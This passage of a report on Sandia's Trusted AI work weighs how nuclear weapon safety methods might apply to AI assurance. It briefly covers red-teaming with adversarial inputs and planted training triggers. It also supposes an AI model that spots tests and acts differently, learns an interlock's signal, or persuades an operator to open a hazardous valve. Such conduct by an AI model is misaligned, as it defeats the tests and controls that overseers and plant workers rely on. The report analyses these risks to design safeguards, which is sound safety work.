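Sandia studies learned models mainly through its Trusted AI initiative. Feddema (2021), in *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, told a workshop of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that 126 of Sandia's internal research projects had a significant AI component in fiscal 2021, up from 80 the year before. Feddema gave several reasons why Sandia could not simply adopt industry's methods:

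- **Sparse data.** Sandia wants to detect counterfeit and aging weapon parts, for example, but has very little data on them and no physical model to fill the gaps.
- **Extrapolation.** Many of its models have to handle cases outside the range of the available data.
- **Adversaries.** An enemy can disguise military targets and save its best tactics for a war, so they will not appear in the training data.

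Some systems also have to decide very quickly, or run on hardware with little space and power. The initiative's research covers the mathematics of AI, efficient and secure systems, and how people use AI and decide whether to trust it. Its 2021 roadmap still listed as a research question whether anyone could guarantee that a learned model was fit for high-consequence decisions.

### Testing systems that contain learned models

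*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a 2023 paper by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, proposes a testing procedure that adapts red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The assessment team includes machine-learning specialists.

The team first examines the infrastructure around the model, since an attacker could swap the saved model for another or change the threshold at which the system acts. The team then attacks the model itself. It might alter an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it, or check whether someone could have planted a hidden trigger in the training data. Finally, the team measures how well the model performs, ideally by retraining it independently and comparing the training data with data from where the model is used.

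The team can use a table of high, medium and low risk to turn the procedure's measurements into a structured judgment. The table is lenient in places. To count as low risk for "model trust", a model needs explanations that an expert has checked, defenses against attack, and estimates of its own uncertainty. It needs only one of the three to count as medium risk, so a model with no defenses against attack could still qualify. The authors also note that known defenses have had limited success.

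Smith and colleagues judge that a team cannot satisfactorily assess a model's performance without access to its training data and source code, which a buyer of a commercial model may not get.

### Credibility and certification

Sandia has also tried to extend its methods for checking computer simulations. Its Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which dates from 2007, rates the evidence for a simulation from Level 0 to Level 3. Level 0 relies on judgment alone and suits low-consequence studies. Level 3 requires independent review and is meant for high-consequence decisions that depend on the simulation.

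*Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) found that only part of this carries over to machine learning. Validation compares a model's predictions with reality, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off they might be. Research on both transfers fairly readily. Verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, is harder to transfer because a learned model does not start from equations. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, but this doesn't mean that training will find the right approximation.

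Acquesta uses models of how an epidemic spreads to illustrate the problem. A modeler can add a neural network to correct for what the standard equations leave out. The network may improve the fit to the data, but it also adds sources of uncertainty, including its design and its learned parameters.

Acquesta described a certification process for trusted AI as a five-year goal. Later that year, in *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darling, Milewicz and colleagues (2024) called existing credibility methods "necessary but insufficient for certification". They proposed checks throughout a model's development, each ending in a yes-or-no decision, for example on whether the model recognizes inputs unlike its training data. The questions they left open included how to set the thresholds and how to trade one goal against another.

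The work was still unfinished in July 2025, when David Stracuzzi, who leads the Trusted AI initiative, spoke to a chapter of INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers. The talk's announcement, INCOSE's *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described an "effort to develop a certification process" and listed the remaining research gaps as a topic. So far this research has produced measurements and a plan for structured judgments, but no proofs that a learned model is safe.

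### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Sandia's most complete public method for rating AI systems is the scorecard in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025). Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues designed it to help people trust an AI system as much as it deserves and no more. Most of them work at Sandia, and others work at Los Alamos.

An expert who knows the system first specifies the user and the task, because the same chatbot may suit a curious student and not a nuclear analyst. The expert then rates five dimensions from Level 1 to Level 4. In abridged form, the criteria are:

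| Dimension | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Performance unknown | Performance known on a similar task | Systematic evaluation on the actual task, with an estimate of uncertainty | All relevant aspects known, including how well users do with the system |
| Bias and robustness quantification | No measurements | Main sources of bias known; at least one measurement each of bias and robustness | Several measurements; users know when not to rely on the system | Measurements of everything known to matter, with estimates of the resulting error |
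| Transparency | Nobody can tell how inputs lead to outputs, or the mechanism is inaccessible | Users have a rough idea of how the system works | Users have an approximate but faithful idea | Users have an accurate idea and know the reasons for outputs |
| Safety and security | No guardrails | Some protections, which users cannot verify | Red-teamed guardrails; only trusted parties see users' data | Protection against sophisticated misuse and all known threats |
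| Usability | No interface, or one for developers only | Basic interface and some training or documentation | Interface improved through formal usability tests | Interface adapts to the individual user |

A system has to meet every criterion for a level to receive it. The authors regard Level 4 as an aspiration for most systems.

They tried the scorecard on two systems. The first was ChatGPT, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. They rated the GPT-4 version, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. The second was a group of PhaseNet models, neural networks that detect the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor data. They rated these for analyzing recorded events in Italy.

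| Dimension | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT got only a 2 for performance because the evidence came from general tests, not from questions on nuclear science. It got a 1 for transparency because users cannot inspect the model's internal parameters. Researchers had identified some of PhaseNet's biases, but nobody had measured its robustness, so it got a 1 for bias and robustness.

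The performance rating reflects how much people know about how well a system performs, so a system can rate highly without performing well. PhaseNet got a 3 even though its recall was about 0.80, meaning it missed about one in five of the signals it should have found. Someone who read the 3 as a mark for accuracy would trust the system too much, which the scorecard is meant to prevent.

The scorecard provides a structured judgment that draws on measurements, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. Some of the evidence is also thin. They support ChatGPT's rating for bias and robustness by listing warnings to users and seventh place on a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, neither of which measures bias. The scorecard doesn't specify the level needed for high-consequence uses, so developers and users have to agree on it.

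### Inspecting weapon ceramics

Sandia is also introducing AI into the production of weapon parts. Technicians inspect ceramic components under a microscope for cracks, chips and voids, which can take up to an hour per part. In *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026), process engineer Jesse Adamczyk estimated that manual inspection in industry is around 80% effective, because people get tired and make mistakes. His team wants the AI to flag more than 99% of defects and cut inspection time to minutes.

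The new equipment takes optical images of the surface and acoustic images of the interior. The AI divides each image into small patches, compares them with patterns it has learned and marks the unusual ones. Operators see the marked image next to the original and can confirm or overrule the AI. If neither the operator nor the AI can identify what was marked, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* (May 2026), the system should be running by early fall.

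The 99% is a goal, and the team needs examples of defects to measure progress toward it. Some kinds occur in one part in a thousand or fewer, so the team sometimes creates examples by hitting a part with a hammer or drawing marks on it. The AI's score on these examples is a good guide to how well it finds real defects only if the two look alike. A hammer can make a crack, but probably not the impurities that can enter a part earlier in production.

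Adamczyk expects operators to catch any defects the AI misses. How often they do depends on whether they search independently. Suppose the AI misses 1% of defects and operators miss 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.2% of defects get past both. If operators look only at what the AI marks, they can't catch the defects it misses, so at least 1% get through.

The software could encourage that habit because it shows the most suspicious images first, so that an operator can pass or reject a part right away. Rejecting a part on that basis is safe, but an operator who passes it may not have studied the images that the AI ranked low. New operators will also train for about a week instead of one to two years, and may be less able to spot a defect without help.

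For now, the operator makes the final decision on each part, so the inspection combines a measurement with human judgment. Adamczyk told Buntz that after years of consistent results, Sandia could reconsider whether it still needs the operator.

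## Does the method carry over to AI?

Adamczyk suggests that years of consistent results might replace the human inspector, which is reasonable for some claims. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, if an AI caught 300 defects in a row, they could say with that confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of defects.

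The Walske criteria are far harder to meet this way. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion. Brewer's smaller figures were for 50% confidence. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

### Why more testing is not enough

AI is easier to test than a weapon in one respect, because a developer can put three million questions to a model but nobody can burn three million warheads. However, the 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three million variations on a few themes provide much less evidence than three million independent trials. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers usually test a model on examples drawn from the same collection as its training data, while real use brings situations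 unlike any of them. Attackers also search for inputs that cause failures rather than choosing inputs at random, so a failure rate of one in a million gives little assurance against them.

A test can also mislead if the thing being tested can recognize it. *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) raises this problem for digital weapon parts. For most flight tests, engineers remove the nuclear explosive and add sensors, which changes the weapon's circuits. Malware could detect the change and stay dormant until a war. In 2017, the WannaCry virus similarly checked for signs of a researcher's test environment and hid if it found them. Epifanovskaya proposes building the sensors permanently into every weapon, so that test weapons and real ones are the same. An AI model that could tell a test from real use would create the same problem, but the remedy would be harder to apply because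 the developer would have to make the whole situation look real, not just the hardware.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that testing alone could justify very high confidence. Aviation standards limit the most critical functions to one failure in a billion hours, and in the version updated in June 2025 they estimate that showing a system meets this limit would take about 115,000 years of testing. Engineers can still justify such confidence in an aircraft because they know how the design works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs, and they use tests to check that understanding. Sandia reached a similar position after its burned circuit boards, when it stopped estimating what a weapon might do in a fire and instead designed the weapon to respond in a way it could explain.

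Learned models are hard to understand in this way. An engineer can review the rules in a conventional braking program, but a neural network's behavior comes from a huge number of learned parameters that nobody chose individually. Researchers who study the inside of these models may eventually provide that understanding. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls aligning opaque models "an intractable problem", though the two-page paper asserts this without demonstrating it. Its practical advice requires only that nobody understands the models well enough today, so it applies even if the problem is eventually solved.

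Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Developers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards that check what it does and block anything dangerous. A guard can often be a simple, conventional program that engineers can analyze completely. One example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which can stop the reactor when conditions become dangerous, regardless of how the main control system reached that point. This is probably the closest thing in their work to a strong link.

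As with a pair of strong links, multiplying the failure rates of a model and its guard is valid only if the two fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate that assumption. A case that the model gets wrong may well be one that the guard's designers overlooked. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that some guards will need AI themselves, for example to recognize a pedestrian.

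### A valve in a hazardous plant

A hypothetical chemical plant illustrates what the weapon principles would require. An AI monitors the plant and recommends when to open a valve on a pressurized tank. Opening the valve at the wrong moment could release toxic gas. The example is this report's own, and so is the reasoning about it except where a source is named.

*Isolation* is the easiest principle to apply. The AI sends its recommendation to a screen and has no connection to the valve's motor. A separate interlock cuts power to the motor whenever the pressure is too high, so the valve stays shut whatever the AI recommends. The interlock has its own gauge, so the AI cannot alter the reading.

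If the interlock contains software, engineers can try to prove that it is correct, as Sandia does for its weapon controllers. Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust the models, because a conventional program can check the proofs.

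But a proof of this kind is about ordinary code, and it covers only a stated property, such as that the interlock always cuts power above a given pressure. It would not show that the AI gives good advice. It is unclear what anyone would try to prove about the advice, because "never recommends opening the valve when it is unsafe" is not yet a mathematical statement.

*Incompatibility* is harder to carry over. The valve needs an opening signal that the AI could not produce by accident, such as a key turned by hand, which a software crash cannot turn. A strong link's pattern protects against stray electricity in the same way, because stray electricity could match the pattern only by chance. But an AI that can read the plant's manuals and write software might learn such a pattern, and could then send any valid electronic signal it had access to.

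Weapon designers have faced a related problem with people. The blog post *nuclear safety* (computers are bad, 2023), which is about these devices, distinguishes a pattern that guards against electrical noise from a code that guards against an unauthorized person. The pattern only has to be unlikely to occur by chance, while the code also has to be secret. For a capable AI, the plant would need the equivalent of the secret code, or a physical key, and would have to keep it out of any computer the AI can reach.

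Even then, the AI could persuade the operator to turn the key, whereas a fire can't persuade anyone to arm a warhead. Every device would still work as designed, because turning the key shows only that the operator meant to open the valve. The interlock still protects against the dangers its designers foresaw. A second operator could also help by checking the plant's instruments before seeing the AI's recommendation, but this relies on human judgment, which Sandia's four levels were supposed to move away from.

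*Inoperability* would mean that the valve predictably loses the ability to open before its other safeguards fail. Designers could fit a spring that pushes the valve shut and a part that melts in a fire, cutting the power that holds the valve open. This works if shutting the valve is always safe. Weapon designers know that in an accident they want the weapon to become unable to detonate, but a plant's designers may not know whether they want the valve shut, because closing it could also block cooling water or trap rising pressure. Switching off the AI is likewise a good fallback only if the staff can still run the plant by hand.

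A developer might try to strengthen the system by having another AI check each recommendation. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it has the same faults, and the common-cause problem that undermines a pair of strong links is much worse. Lohn notes that car makers' standards allow a very safe function to be built from less reliable components, but only with enough independence and redundancy. Models from different companies might differ more than copies do, though they may have learned from much of the same data. A pressure gauge and a simple circuit have less in common with the AI than a copy or another company's model does.

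Many harmful uses of AI involve nothing like a valve. Bloomfield and Rushby mention systems that help someone make a biological weapon or run a campaign to influence an election, where the danger comes from the AI's abilities rather than a malfunction. Someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials and equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell, but propaganda reaches its audience without any comparable check. Supplier controls work whichever AI the buyer used, though they depend on many organizations outside the developer's control.

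Guards may also reduce the benefit of AI. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, objects to the idea of isolating a learned model so that its errors cannot spread. If other components rely on the model, its errors threaten them, and if none do, the model is hardly worth having. This is too pessimistic for the valve, because a simple circuit can recognize excessive pressure and the AI could still find the most efficient time to open the valve within the limits that the interlock enforces. The objection is stronger where nobody can write down the limits, as in medical diagnosis, where no simple circuit can recognize an error.

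### What the weapons record can show

Some people in AI safety find strong and weak links encouraging. They argue that these devices probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions, that inventing them took technical insight, and that little-known engineers had to push for them. The weapons program also shows that governments will sometimes pay for safety even when it makes a system less ready for use. They think some of what weapon engineers learned about handling uncertain risks might apply to AI. But they also have doubts about the comparison, because a weapon has no intelligence of its own and decades without nuclear war may be a poor guide to living with intelligent machines.

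The history also shows how long a good design can take to be adopted. Sandia outlined its modern safety scheme in 1969. In February 1974 its engineers proposed fitting the new devices to older bombs that crews kept ready on aircraft. According to Stevens, two of Sandia's vice presidents objected that this would suggest Sandia had been imperfect and would take resources from new research. In November another vice president, Glenn Fowler, put the concerns in a letter to Washington anyway. He called for retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others by 1985, and recommended keeping them on alert until then only where national security absolutely required it.

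Stevens describes most of the response as delay through demands for detailed studies. Sandia's staff kept showing visitors the burned circuit boards, and by 1990 they had briefed some 5,000 people. In March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile but accepted only two of the proposed retrofit programs. It wanted more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17. The government eventually carried out three hardware retrofits and made other improvements by retiring weapons early or changing how it deployed them.

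The SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers, stayed on alert until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered crews to take it off the aircraft. He made the removal permanent that December. Sandia had outlined the safer design 21 years earlier. AI developers can update a model they control much faster than a government can refit a warhead, but they cannot recall one that other people have already downloaded.

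The absence of accidental nuclear detonations is weak evidence that the weapons were safe enough all along. The accidents at Goldsboro, Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule involved 15 weapons in all. If each weapon counts as an independent trial, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the chance of a nuclear detonation was below about 20% per weapon. Even that limit is too low, because weapons on the same aircraft went through the same accident and so were not independent trials.

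Normal conditions offer many more weapons to count, but the Walske limit is also much stricter. If 10,000 weapons each completed a lifetime without a detonation, the upper bound on the chance of one per lifetime would be about three in 10,000, or 300,000 times the limit. The record fits either an excellent design or a mediocre one that was lucky. Sandia's better evidence comes from its tests of materials and devices, which show why a particular weapon should stay safe. A long period without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence of safety, especially if the systems changed every few months.

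### Could anyone verify a numerical limit for AI?

In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, argues that this is not enough, because an operator may trust a false warning from an AI or have too little time to check it. Saltini and Pan want governments to agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, and suggest less than one in ten million per year as an example.

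Their model is the regulation of civilian reactors. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Such a limit lets designers choose how to meet it, which matters when the technology changes quickly and countries use it differently. To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram of everything that has to go wrong between the first fault and the disaster. For nuclear command, a tree might start with an AI reporting a missile attack that isn't happening, then branch according to whether other systems correct the report and whether people check the original data.

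With some invented numbers, the method looks promising. Suppose that the AI makes such a report once in ten years, that automatic checks miss one false report in 1,000, and that people miss one in 1,000 of those that remain. The annual risk is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, right at the suggested limit. Now suppose that people are more trusting once a report has passed the automatic checks, and accept one in ten. The risk rises to one in 100,000 per year. To find out which figure is closer, analysts would need to know how officers behave in a real crisis, and an exercise may not tell them if the officers know it is an exercise.

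Unlike Walske's accident limit, Saltini and Pan's limit includes the frequency of the first fault. A government could therefore claim to meet it by assuming that its AI almost never reports a false attack, without improving any later safeguards.

Epifanovskaya argued in the same publication in 2022 that software testing could not meet the Walske criteria for weapon parts, because even a small program has too many possible states to test them all. Epifanovskaya proposed requiring formal methods and designing weapon software for verification from the start. That may be possible for a small controller, but it would not verify Saltini and Pan's number, which also depends on learned models and human behavior.

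Carchidi argues against learned models more generally, citing a National Academies report on safety-critical machine learning that calls the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% safety "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Demonstrating the higher figure by testing would take about 30 billion trials without a failure. One of Carchidi's examples is a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems, but under 24% of longer ones. A conventional planning program solved them all. Newer models have since replaced o1-preview, so its scores are a poor guide to current abilities. The planner's advantage in guarantees is more lasting, because its reliability on these problems follows from its algorithm. Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine learned models with explicit rules.

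Saltini and Pan concede that confident estimates for nuclear command may be infeasible. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. But it could also hide this if officials treated a calculated figure as proof of safety. A rival government also could not check the calculation without details of the command system that no nuclear power is likely to share.

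Nuclear weapon safety offers a precedent for using numbers that are hard to verify. The Energy Department long held that weapon hardware behaves too unpredictably in accidents for anyone to calculate the risk. Stevens reports that when a Defense Department official insisted on a numerical study of the SRAM-A anyway, the results supported the Energy Department's judgment that the missile was not safe enough. Sandia also could not prove by testing that its weapons met Walske's limits, but the limits pushed it toward a design with physical properties it could test. A numerical limit for AI in nuclear command could have a similar effect if governments kept AI out of any function where they could not support a claim that it met the limit.
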